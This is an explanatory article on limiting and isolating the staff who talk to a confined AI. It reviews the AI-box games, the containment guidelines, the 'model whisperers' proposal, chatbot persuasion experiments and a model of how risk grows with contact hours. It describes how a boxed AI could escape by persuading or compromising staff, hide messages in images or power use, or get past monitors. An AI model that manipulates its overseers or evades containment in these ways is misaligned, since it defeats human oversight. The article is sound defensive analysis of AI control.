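# Restricting and isolating the people who talk to a confined AI: how staff firewalls work and where they fail

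## What the proposal is and where it came from

A staff firewall is an organisational barrier that limits who may talk to a confined AI, what those people may do and whom they may influence. A confined AI, or boxed AI, is a system whose developers deliberately restrict its access to the outside world. Typically it has no internet connection, controls no machinery and cannot copy itself to other computers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms.

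Babcock and colleagues regard confinement as a temporary tool for testing an advanced AI whose abilities and motives are unknown, to be used until its makers can build one that doesn't need to be confined. Much of the work of confining an AI is ordinary computer security, including network firewalls, which filter traffic between computers. A staff firewall instead restricts the people who talk to the AI. A network firewall can block a connection from the AI's machine to an outside server, but it can't stop an engineer who finds the AI's answer convincing from asking a colleague to lift a few restrictions.

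### Why people remain at the boundary

An AI that nobody can question or read is safe but useless, so someone has to receive its output. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, includes such a person in its definition of boxing, which isolates a powerful system except for limited communication with its "human liaison".

Developers can restrict a confined AI's output. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) accept that an AI that could only answer a small number of multiple-choice questions would have little chance of persuading someone to release it. They add that this restriction would make the system much less useful and much harder to develop and study. Developers can also replace human questioners with pre-written tests or a weaker AI system. Somebody still reads the scores, however, and Babcock and colleagues think that even log files and metrics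 require great care if the system is clever enough. The term "AI-facing staff" therefore covers both people who exchange messages with a confined AI and people who only read its raw output.

Testing makes the difficulty worse, because developers box the AI to learn whether it is dangerous, and they learn this through contact with it. As the same paper points out, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Developers can at least look for software flaws that would let the AI escape and fix them. They can't fix human weaknesses this way, so the staff firewall changes the circumstances of the person who reads the results.

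### The parts of the proposal

An organisation that adopts the idea starts by choosing a few people and shutting everyone else out of the exchange. It can then screen and train those few with care. Babcock and colleagues think this makes the problem easier than the usual one in corporate security, which is to prevent mistakes by laypeople spread through a large company, though they also warn that the chosen few could face extremely clever trickery. (Whether fewer people also means less risk depends on how much talking each of them does.)

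The organisation also limits the power of the people it has chosen. They cannot change the AI's code or permissions, and they hold no release authority, which is the power to widen the AI's access, copy it or loosen its restrictions. Even if the AI wins over a member of the AI-facing staff, that person cannot release it. Security specialists call the general principle separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single person can complete a dangerous action alone.

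An organisation can also narrow the channel, which is the route and format by which messages pass between the AI and the staff. It can limit messages to plain text, slow them down or have a weaker model paraphrase them. A narrower channel gives the AI fewer ways to influence the staff, but it also reduces what they can learn from the AI.

These measures leave a gap, because a person without any power can talk to someone who has it. The last part of the proposal therefore keeps AI-facing staff apart from the rest of the organisation, above all from those with release authority. This is the most awkward part, because the organisation put these people at the terminal to learn from their reports and now has to be wary of what they report. Some of them may be compromised, meaning that they have come, knowingly or not, to act for the AI's ends against the organisation's intent. A compromised person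 may then become a vector, through whom the AI influences people who have never talked to it.

### The dispute of 2002 and the role-play games

In July 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the risks of machines more intelligent than people. That month he sketched a conversation he expected his readers to recognise, in a mailing-list message titled *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). One speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI well beyond human ability would simply convince them, since people are not secure. The programmers at the terminal have both the most contact with the AI and the most power over it, whereas later writers kept the terminal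 but put other people at it.

Yudkowsky tried to settle the dispute with a game. He played the AI over a private text chat, and a sceptic played the gatekeeper, who could let the AI out or refuse. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and would get $10 if he kept the AI in for at least two hours. David McFadzean played in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

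After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist by any means, including illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or favours. Only a voluntary release counts, so a gatekeeper who types the wrong phrase by mistake has not lost. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent.

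Other people took up the game. According to Bloom and Multicore, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, and he and Yudkowsky each got out in many of their games but not all. A player who writes as Tuxedage won a game and wanted to know whether he had won by skill or luck, so he played the two highest bidders next. He lost to both. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of letting the AI out.

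This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There are only a few dozen games, and the players are an unusual sample. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a far superior AI would persuade them, and the later opponents were people willing to pay. Corwin avoided that bias by approaching his own subjects and setting no time limit, but his results may depend on whom he approached. The gatekeeper who lost the first of the high-stakes games said afterwards that he had meant to be indifferent to the money because he was interested in the method, and that he still favoured boxing. A release in the game therefore need not mean that anyone was convinced that boxing fails.

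The secrecy rule weakens the evidence more than the small number of games does. Yudkowsky adopted it so that doubters could not read a transcript and declare that they would have resisted. It also means that, for most of the games, outsiders cannot tell why the gatekeeper gave in, whether a second gatekeeper would have done the same, or whether anything in the exchange would carry over to a real laboratory. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came with large sums at stake, but three high-stakes games are too few to support much of a conclusion. Two distortions also bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The player acting as the AI had only human ability, which would make the games too reassuring, and the gatekeeper knew that nothing real would get loose, which would make them too alarming.

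It remains true that some people who are certain they would refuse do not refuse. This modest point is enough to undermine the first speaker's plan in Yudkowsky's sketch, because that plan depends on the programmers' resolve.

It tells us much less about a staff firewall, because the protocol gives a single gatekeeper the sole power and the recognised right to release the AI, and forbids consulting a committee or a friend. A staff firewall is meant to abolish that arrangement. Yudkowsky listed several variants that he had not tried, including one in which a committee must agree before the AI goes free and another in which the gatekeeper is physically able to release the AI but has no right to. Those variants are closer to the conditions of a staff firewall, but the published results do not cover them.

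### From gatekeepers to people without power

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), published ten years after the first games, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how to confine an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They called the human part of such a project a point of exceptional vulnerability, and they would forbid long, undirected conversations with the system. This rule limits how people talk to the AI but doesn't specify who should talk to it.

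Babcock and colleagues turned that into a security setting in their 2016 paper, which describes a container that enforces a policy on whom the AI may communicate with and through what media. The developers have to write the policy, which should depend on how intelligent they believe the AI to be. The paper suggests that past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an AI they do not trust. Leaving the policy to the developers is sensible, but they must base it on a guess about the AI's ability, before they have run the tests that would correct the guess. The paper bases its suggestion partly on the role-play games, so those anecdotes have influenced the literature more than their quality warrants.

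The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues cover the human risks in more detail. Besides persuasion by the AI, they worry that an employee might release it deliberately for ideological reasons, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. They also consider messages that reach people outside the chosen group, for instance hidden in an image. An action that frees the AI can look harmless, and a person who does not understand what plugging in a cable would do is easier to manipulate than a trained one. A list of authorised staff therefore helps only to the extent that the organisation can keep the output away from everybody else. Babcock and colleagues say that countermeasures to protect the staff had not yet been explored, so their effectiveness was unknown.

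The fullest statement of the staff firewall is *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a post on the forum LessWrong building on a shorter list of measures that a writer named Kori published in 2025. Its author considers two ways an AI might get out. It could break the security of the computers it runs on, or it could persuade its operators. AI companies work hard on computer security because the same defences also keep foreign governments from stealing their models. Persuasion gets less attention, and the author thinks it should get more, while conceding that giving it less is mostly justified because the leading companies do not train their systems to be persuasive.

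The post's top recommendation is that only people in a designated position, called "model whisperers", interact with a newly trained model. They have no other relevant access to the company's infrastructure, they work in pairs with different backgrounds, and the model should keep no long-term memory of who they are. An appendix sets out rules for the position under the personnel security headings of a catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Under these rules, the company never transfers a whisperer to another job, especially one involving the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the company's long-term direction. A whisperer who tries to get colleagues or outsiders to talk to the model loses the position within 24 hours.

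The arrangement is temporary. The post lists it among the measures for the period before deployment. Other employees may talk to the model once it has passed checks for dangerous persuasiveness, if nobody has modified it since. After public release, there is no small group left to isolate, and the measures for that stage are fast ways to withdraw the model or return to the previous one.

The proposal is also untested. To test it, the author proposes training a capable model to steer conversations with a weaker model standing in for the human staff. The author expects this would probably produce abnormal inputs that make the weaker model fail, rather than anything like a long human conversation.

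### Three assumptions

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* sets out the assumptions on which its measures depend, which is more than the earlier literature did. They are:

- **Influence is hard to detect.** Neither other people nor automated systems can easily tell that an AI is manipulating someone.
- **Influence does not spread from person to person.** An AI cannot turn Alice into somebody who persuades Bob by similar means, if she had no such ability before.
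- **Influence works gradually.** No handful of words overturns a person's judgement at once.

The assumption about detection is the pessimistic one. If it is false, the organisation could also watch the conversations and step in. The author gives it only a 45 percent chance of being true, and *LLM Wardens* (2026) provides some evidence against it. In that study of 120 participants, warnings from a monitoring model cut an adversarial AI's success rate at steering decisions from 65.4 to 30.4 percent.

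Rationing the staff's time with the AI is worthwhile only if its influence is gradual, because a limit on hours would protect nobody if a single message could do the damage. The author considers ten common English words fairly safe, but is less confident about ten strings of arbitrary characters and even less confident about five seconds of unrestricted audio. This is presumably one reason the post proposes starting with text alone and adding images, sound and video later.

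The assumption that influence does not spread matters most, because isolating a few people does little good if each of them can pass on what the AI has done to them. The author allows one exception, for information so compelling that Alice would want to share it with as many people as possible. But the assumption is narrower than its name, "Non-Infection", suggests. It rules out Alice gaining a new power to persuade, but she can still argue for what she now believes with the credibility she already had, which may be enough to convince Bob if he has trusted her for years.

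## How far talking with an AI changes what people think and do

No published experiment has measured how much a confined AI can influence the people who talk to it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which commercial chatbots try to persuade members of the public, usually for a few minutes and often about politics. These experiments show roughly how much influence a staff firewall would have to withstand if the confined AI were no more persuasive than current products. Some also test measures that a firewall would use.

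### AI against debating champions and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far of AI and skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed a written prompt.

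The AI did better than every group of humans. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

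The tournament had 1,154 entrants. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policy proposals, did about eight hours of paid research on them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations on the job. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual workers and debaters, and none was higher than the AI's.

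Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They gained 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had collected donations for years. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. The AI therefore also outperformed the canvassers when real money was involved, though the sums were small and participants had only just received the money.

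An average shift of about 13 points on a 100-point scale is substantial for a 15-minute conversation. But we can't tell from the average how many people changed sides, and an organisation that runs a staff firewall would care more about the few people whose views shifted most.

### The same AI at human speed

The AI in these conversations wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

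The researchers attribute the lead to the amount of information in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

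This result is encouraging for designers of staff firewalls because it suggests that throttling, which means cutting the amount or variety of output, removes part of the AI's influence. But the slowed AI still persuaded people about as well as coached debating champions did. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so we cannot tell which restriction reduced the AI's influence. Conversations also lasted at most ten turns. With more time, a slow AI might deliver the claims it had no room for here, in which case throttling would protect staff only if the organisation also limited their contact hours.

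Some AI-facing staff only read what the AI writes and never converse with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 percent. The single message still had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect, so an organisation that stops its staff from replying to the AI reduces its influence on them but does not eliminate it.

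### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rate the proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

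A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that people's moral judgments were still shifted two weeks after a short conversation. The follow-up had only 47 participants, most of them young adults, so the study adds little to the larger ones except a hint that the effect extends beyond politics.

The fading helps an organisation that can rest its staff between sessions or wait before acting on their advice. It helps less against a single harmful action, which a compromised person could take the same afternoon. The participants also had no further sessions with the AI, whereas AI-facing staff return to it the next morning.

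### Repeated contact

The most important open question about persuasion for a staff firewall is whether influence builds up over many conversations. There is little evidence on it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as future work.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents data that others could use to study how far talking with an AI changes people's opinions. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks, always to the same model and on the same topic, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After every session they rated how far their opinion had changed and how firmly they held their original view. Any analysis will have to allow for dropout, since 2,644 people registered and only 814 finished all four weeks. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy to talk to an AI. Self-rated change is also a weaker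 measure than asking for an opinion before and after.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) followed 576 American adults through several rounds of an experiment with animated AI characters that talked about the environment. Talking to a character led people to choose more sustainable products immediately afterwards than a parallel text-only conversation did. This somewhat supports the proposal to start staff on text and add other media later. In the later rounds, a beluga whale character produced the clearest difference from the group that had talked to nobody. But by then participants had been through more than one session, so the result cannot separate the lasting effect of the first session from the effect of the later ones.

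Repeated contact may also change people without persuading them of anything. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so according to the paper this may be a passing effect of what they had just done. If the preference lasts, it would be a problem for a firewall that relies on rationing contact, because staff would come to want more of what the organisation is trying to limit.

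Nobody yet knows whether a hundred hours with an AI influences people far more than one hour does, or whether people learn to resist. Limiting contact hours is therefore a sensible precaution, but no experiment shows where the limit should be.

### Whether it helps to know

Knowing that they are dealing with an AI does not seem to be enough alone to protect AI-facing staff from persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages about four policy proposals. The messages shifted readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, with no significant difference between messages labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled.

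Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the same idea in conversation and added a stronger warning. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group got no notice. A second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the label and also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

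The chatbot moved the first group by 12.6 points and the second by 13.1, so the label made little difference. People probably didn't need it, since 98 to 99 percent of every group, labelled or not, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Among those who had read the instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not cut it short and, if anything, wrote slightly more than the people who had no notice.

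Half of the effect remained. These people still moved towards the chatbot's position even though they knew which view it was promoting and that it had been instructed to hide this.

AI-facing staff would be less well informed than that. Developers confine an AI because they do not know what it is trying to achieve, so they cannot tell staff its real instructions. At most, they can warn staff that the AI may be trying to influence them in some unknown direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test such a warning, which would tell staff more than the label did but less than the full disclosure. They caution that the benefit of a disclosure may wear off as people get used to it, which is a particular worry for staff who would see the same warning every day.

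A warning that responds to the conversation, like those from the monitoring model in *LLM Wardens*, may work better than a fixed one. An organisation that used such warnings would be relying on the monitor, and would have to ask whether a cleverer AI could get past it.

### Professionals who check an AI's answers

People who check an AI's answers for a living resemble AI-facing staff more closely than survey participants do, because survey participants have no duty to be sceptical.

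Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. They were analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When the consultants asked for justification or pushed back, the model usually defended its first answer instead of reconsidering it, and it did so more intensely the harder they pushed, even when it was wrong. Questioning an AI is the ordinary way to find out whether it can be trusted, but in this study it exposed the questioner to more persuasion.

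The study has several weaknesses as evidence about staff firewalls. Walsh describes how the model replied but does not say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer. The study's size is also unclear. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which presumably includes the 72. Stephen Downes points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that stood by its recommendation was not necessarily doing anything wrong.

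An earlier experiment at the same firm did measure how people performed. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond the model's abilities did 23 percent worse than those who worked without it. Even those who had been told beforehand that the tool might give wrong answers did not challenge it. Trust or haste may explain this as much as persuasion does. The cause hardly matters for a firewall, because a staff member who passes on the AI's mistaken conclusion without checking it still carries the AI's influence outside.

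Later models may well respond differently to a challenge, and evidence about professionals who use them is scarce. The modest lesson for now is that professional training and a general warning are not enough to make people test an AI's answers properly. People should do some of that testing outside the conversation, which is also the advice in the consultant study.

### From a policy question to a broken rule

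None of these people had to decide whether to break a rule for an AI. Someone who warms to a policy proposal after a 15-minute conversation gives up nothing, whereas an employee who copies a file for a confined AI knowingly breaks a rule, may lose their job, and has probably been warned many times that the AI might ask for exactly this. The organisation has also screened its staff, while the experiments recruited from the general public. The persuasion figures therefore probably exaggerate how easily an AI could talk a staff member into an open breach.

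Other differences make the figures too reassuring. The participants spent minutes talking to commercial products of known ability, while staff might spend months talking to a new system whose abilities they are there to discover. A confined AI might also need to persuade only one susceptible staff member, not the average person, and it would not have to ask for anything that looked like a breach. A staff member with no power to release the AI can still write a favourable report about it, which is much closer to changing one's mind about a policy than to stealing a file.

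*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests that we can't use a change in people's opinions to predict how likely they are to act. It compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition. In a second experiment, how much people felt they had learned strongly predicted the change in their attitudes (a correlation of 0.85) but did not predict what they did (−0.16). An opinion test may therefore be a poor guide to how well an AI can get people to act. The more worrying possibility is that an AI with a low score may still be good at it.

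*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and in some conditions also told it to use manipulative methods. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country. If findings about policy do not carry over to finance, we should not expect them to carry over to security decisions inside an AI laboratory.

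Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulation did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. This is a problem for an organisation that plans to protect its staff by reading the transcripts, because the amount of manipulation in a transcript may not show whether the conversation changed the staff member's mind.

Another difference favours the firewall. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that the AI's lead might not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. Staff members know and trust their colleagues, at least at first.

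### The dispute over extreme persuasion

Some advocates of staff firewalls fear a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Nobody has demonstrated persuasion of that kind, and sceptics doubt that it is possible.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford cites experiments in which the amount of information in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whatever strategy the researchers asked the models to use. He concludes that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a person's mind, and that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, which he thinks is a good thing. The economist Bryan Caplan put the point more bluntly on a podcast in 2023, saying that no intelligence, however great, could talk him into suicide with ten words.

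The later results give the sceptics some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, its advantage over the best humans disappeared, as one would expect if the advantage came from how much it could say. Such an advantage should also have a limit, because people can read only so fast. There is a theoretical reason for doubt too, acknowledged even in the post that proposed model whisperers. Human minds are difficult to steer reliably because they differ from one another, behave partly at random and reveal only part of what is going on in them.

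Persuasion by evidence and argument can still mislead people if the evidence is bad. Stafford's account is reassuring if people can tell good claims from bad ones, but the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments largely could not. Ordinary persuasion at this level may be enough to compromise somebody over several months, particularly if the AI knows more about the subject than they do and they cannot independently check its claims.

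The absence of a demonstration is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the systems people worry about do not exist yet. Earlier AI systems could not match professional debaters, but later ones beat champions by a few points, so the early failures did not mark a permanent limit. Still, this progress does not show that AI could go on to overpower people, and the sceptics are right that this remains a conjecture.

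Even if the sceptics are right, the case for a staff firewall is not much weaker. A firewall makes sense against influence that is strong but gradual and that works through ordinary argument, and the sceptics and the experiments both describe influence of roughly that kind. The sceptics' position would rule out only the threat that a few sentences could overturn anyone's judgement. A firewall could not handle that threat anyway, and the right policy would be to let nobody read the output at all.

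### Why nobody has tested a staff firewall

A realistic test would need an AI that is far more persuasive than current systems and is trying to get out. As far as anyone knows, no organisation has one. Human experts are a poor substitute because the most persuasive people are expensive to hire, and commercial models are already more persuasive than the experts whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

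The test would also need staff who believe that the danger is real. Staff who knew they were in an experiment would be like the gatekeepers in the role-play games, who knew that nothing would get loose. But if the organisation didn't tell them, it would be secretly exposing its own employees to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in experiments on people, so they settled for small, mostly symbolic losses. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites the same ethical obstacle, along with the cost, and measures only whether a model tries to persuade. Its topics include the claim that a user should give the model full control of a computer system, but another AI plays the user.

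An organisation would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its firewall fails in fewer than one case in a hundred. But a firewall has only a handful of staff, and repeated trials on the same few people are not independent.

The post that proposed model whisperers would avoid these problems by replacing the staff with a weaker AI model. The experimenter leaves that model unchanged and trains the stronger one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for steering the conversation to an outcome fixed in advance, as quickly or as reliably as it can. The experimenter can then add the firewall's rules, such as a limit on message length, and see which of them reduce the success rate. Such a test is cheap and harms nobody, and 300 trials would be easy to run.

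The test's weakness is that it uses a weaker model in place of the human staff. The abnormal inputs that the post's author expects, with 65 percent confidence, could produce misleading results as well as useless ones. For example, one rule requires a third model to paraphrase everything the AI writes. Paraphrasing would probably destroy a strange string of characters that happens to confuse the weaker model, so the rule would look excellent in the test. But the human staff would be facing good arguments, which survive paraphrasing.

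Kowal and colleagues call such simulations unrealistic and unreliable as models of belief. A staff firewall depends partly on people having careers to lose, sleeping on decisions and working beside the same colleagues for years, none of which applies to a language model. The method also requires someone to train a capable model to steer the people it talks to. AI companies have mostly refrained from doing that, and the resulting model would itself need careful confinement.

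The substitute may still be worth running to find mistakes in the rules, such as a message that skips the paraphrasing step, but it should not give anyone confidence that the rules would protect a person. Low-stakes experiments on people are more informative about that, and some of the necessary work already exists. Hackenburg and colleagues in effect tested throttling, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a warning about intent. But in all of these experiments the person who talked to the AI also made the decision, so the experiments offer no evidence about the effect of giving the decision to somebody else, as a staff firewall does.

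## How many people talk to the AI, which people, and for how long

### Who counts as AI-facing

Reading the AI's raw output counts as contact, so a list of AI-facing staff should include the engineer who reads the AI's logs, the reviewer who checks code it has written and the manager who opens its unedited report, as well as the people at the terminal. Babcock and colleagues advise care with log files. They also want the container to guarantee that logs and debugging tools show what the AI really computed, so that the AI cannot mislead a programmer who inspects its state.

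That requirement suggests a rough test: the more control the AI has over what someone sees, the stronger the case for counting that person as AI-facing. Someone who reads the AI's written reasoning clearly counts, but someone who sees only a pass rate from a fixed set of tests barely does. There is no sharp cut-off, since Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI could in principle vary its computation to send messages through the graph of its power use.

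The people who respond to alarms are hard to shield from the AI. If the AI trips a detector by attempting something forbidden, somebody has to find out what it did by reading material it produced when it was behaving most suspiciously. The 2017 guidelines suggest that detection systems might need to censor the details. But an investigator who sees only a censored account may be unable to tell a real attempt from a false alarm, and the same guidelines warn that developers may ignore or disable alarms that seem false.

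An organisation with five people at the terminal and 40 who read the transcripts therefore has 45 AI-facing staff. An hour of reading is probably less risky than an hour of talking, because a single written message persuades people less than a conversation does. Reading should still count towards a person's contact hours.

### The argument for a small group

The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues favour a small group because its members can be carefully screened and trained. The guidelines also warn that the AI would then direct its trickery at those few people, but do not weigh the two points against each other. If the amount of work is fixed, removing people from the group means more hours with the AI for those who remain. Whether a smaller group is worthwhile depends on how a person's risk grows with time spent in contact with the AI, as a simple model shows.

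### A model of the trade-off

Suppose the work requires H hours of contact with the AI, split equally among n people, so each person spends h = H/n hours. Let a person's accumulated risk be c·h^a. The constant c measures how susceptible the person is, and the exponent a determines whether risk builds up at a steady rate (a = 1), an increasing rate (a > 1) or a decreasing rate (a < 1).

The chance that one person is still uncompromised after h hours is exp(−c·h^a), where exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. If people succumb independently of each other, we multiply these chances together to get the chance that nobody is compromised. The chance that at least one person is compromised is therefore:

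1 − exp(−c·H^a·n^(1−a))

The table gives this chance for 1,000 hours of work. Nobody has measured c or a, so the numbers are only examples. Each row uses a value of c that makes a person's risk about 1 percent after 100 hours, so the rows differ only in how the risk builds up.

| How risk builds up | a | c | 50 people, 20 hours each | 5 people, 200 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 1 | 0.0001 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
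| At an increasing rate | 1.5 | 0.00001 | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| At a decreasing rate | 0.5 | 0.001 | 20.0% | 6.8% |

In the first row, every hour of conversation carries the same risk no matter who talks to the AI, so the number of people makes no difference. The organisation can therefore choose a small group, to screen people better, without increasing the risk.

In the second row, long exposure is disproportionately dangerous, as it might be with an AI that gradually learns how a person thinks or slowly earns their trust. Each of the five people has a risk of about 2.8 percent, roughly 32 times the risk of about 0.09 percent for each of the fifty. Since there are a tenth as many people, the total risk with five is about three times as high as with fifty.

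The third row shows the opposite case, in which the first hours are the most dangerous, perhaps because people learn to recognize the AI's habits, or because the susceptible ones give in early and those who remain are more resistant. Each additional person adds more of these dangerous first hours, so a small group is safer.

The model can also be used to calculate how much screening must reduce susceptibility to offset the risk of using fewer people. Cutting the group from fifty to five multiplies the total accumulated risk by 10^(a−1) if susceptibility stays the same. With a = 1.5 this factor is about 3.2, so the smaller group is safer only if its members are less than a third as susceptible as the original fifty, which means reducing c by more than 68 percent. The necessary reduction is 37 percent with a = 1.2 and 90 percent with a = 2. If a is 1 or less, concentrating the conversations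 among fewer people doesn't increase the total risk, so any reduction in c from screening makes the smaller group safer.

Reducing the total hours lowers the chance whatever the exponent is. If five people shared 500 hours instead of 1,000, the chance would fall to 4.9 percent in all three rows. Working in pairs doubles the hours of exposure, which raises the chance unless having a partner present makes each person harder to influence.

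The assumption of independence is the model's weakest part. If the AI remembers earlier sessions, it can practise on the first people and use what it learns on later ones. Spreading the hours across fifty people would then protect them less than the second row suggests. The 2017 guidelines list preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs as a measure with a moderate cost. The model also uses the same c for everybody. In practice, an organisation that needs fifty people will have to accept some it would have rejected if it needed five.

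### What is known about the exponent

No one has estimated a for contact with an AI. The closest large body of data comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to see who falls for them, and the records show whether people who fail once fail again.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 such campaigns sent to 19,341 employees of a research university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who had not. Clicking once could make people more vulnerable, or some people could always be more vulnerable than others. The researchers separated the two effects statistically and attributed between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage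 points of the gap to the earlier click. They concluded that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees.

If contact with an AI works the same way, the third row of the table is closer to the truth than the second. Each new person might be one of the susceptible ones, so a small, well-chosen group is the better policy. However, the phishing results probably understate how far influence builds up, because the senders of the test messages did not adapt to each recipient over hours of conversation, as a confined AI might. The study also found that an earlier click had a stronger effect when the next message used similar persuasive cues. An AI that noticed what worked on somebody could keep using it.

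### Screening

Specialists in personnel security have spent decades trying to tell who will betray an employer's trust, but they still struggle to find valid predictors. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, review the field to apply its lessons to AI systems that organisations trust with access, and describe it as an immature discipline that relies on custom and has limited evidence behind it. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with insider behaviour, but they raise the risk only slightly.

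Martin and Mercer distinguish an employer's checks before trusting someone from its checks afterwards. Most known insiders became active after they joined, and fewer arrived with hostile intentions. This count may miss the most capable infiltrators, because it includes only insiders who were caught. Initial checks can help against a spy or an employee who already wants to free the AI for ideological reasons. They will be weaker against influence by the AI, which begins only when the person starts the job.

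The proposed rules for model whisperers include checks of both kinds. The company screens candidates for good psychological health, in themselves and their families, and for low neuroticism and resistance to stress. Choosing calm people is sensible because the high stakes can cause stress, which leads to mistakes. But no study shows that calm people are harder to persuade with a good argument. The best evaluators may be those who take unfamiliar arguments seriously, which could plausibly make them easier for the AI to persuade.

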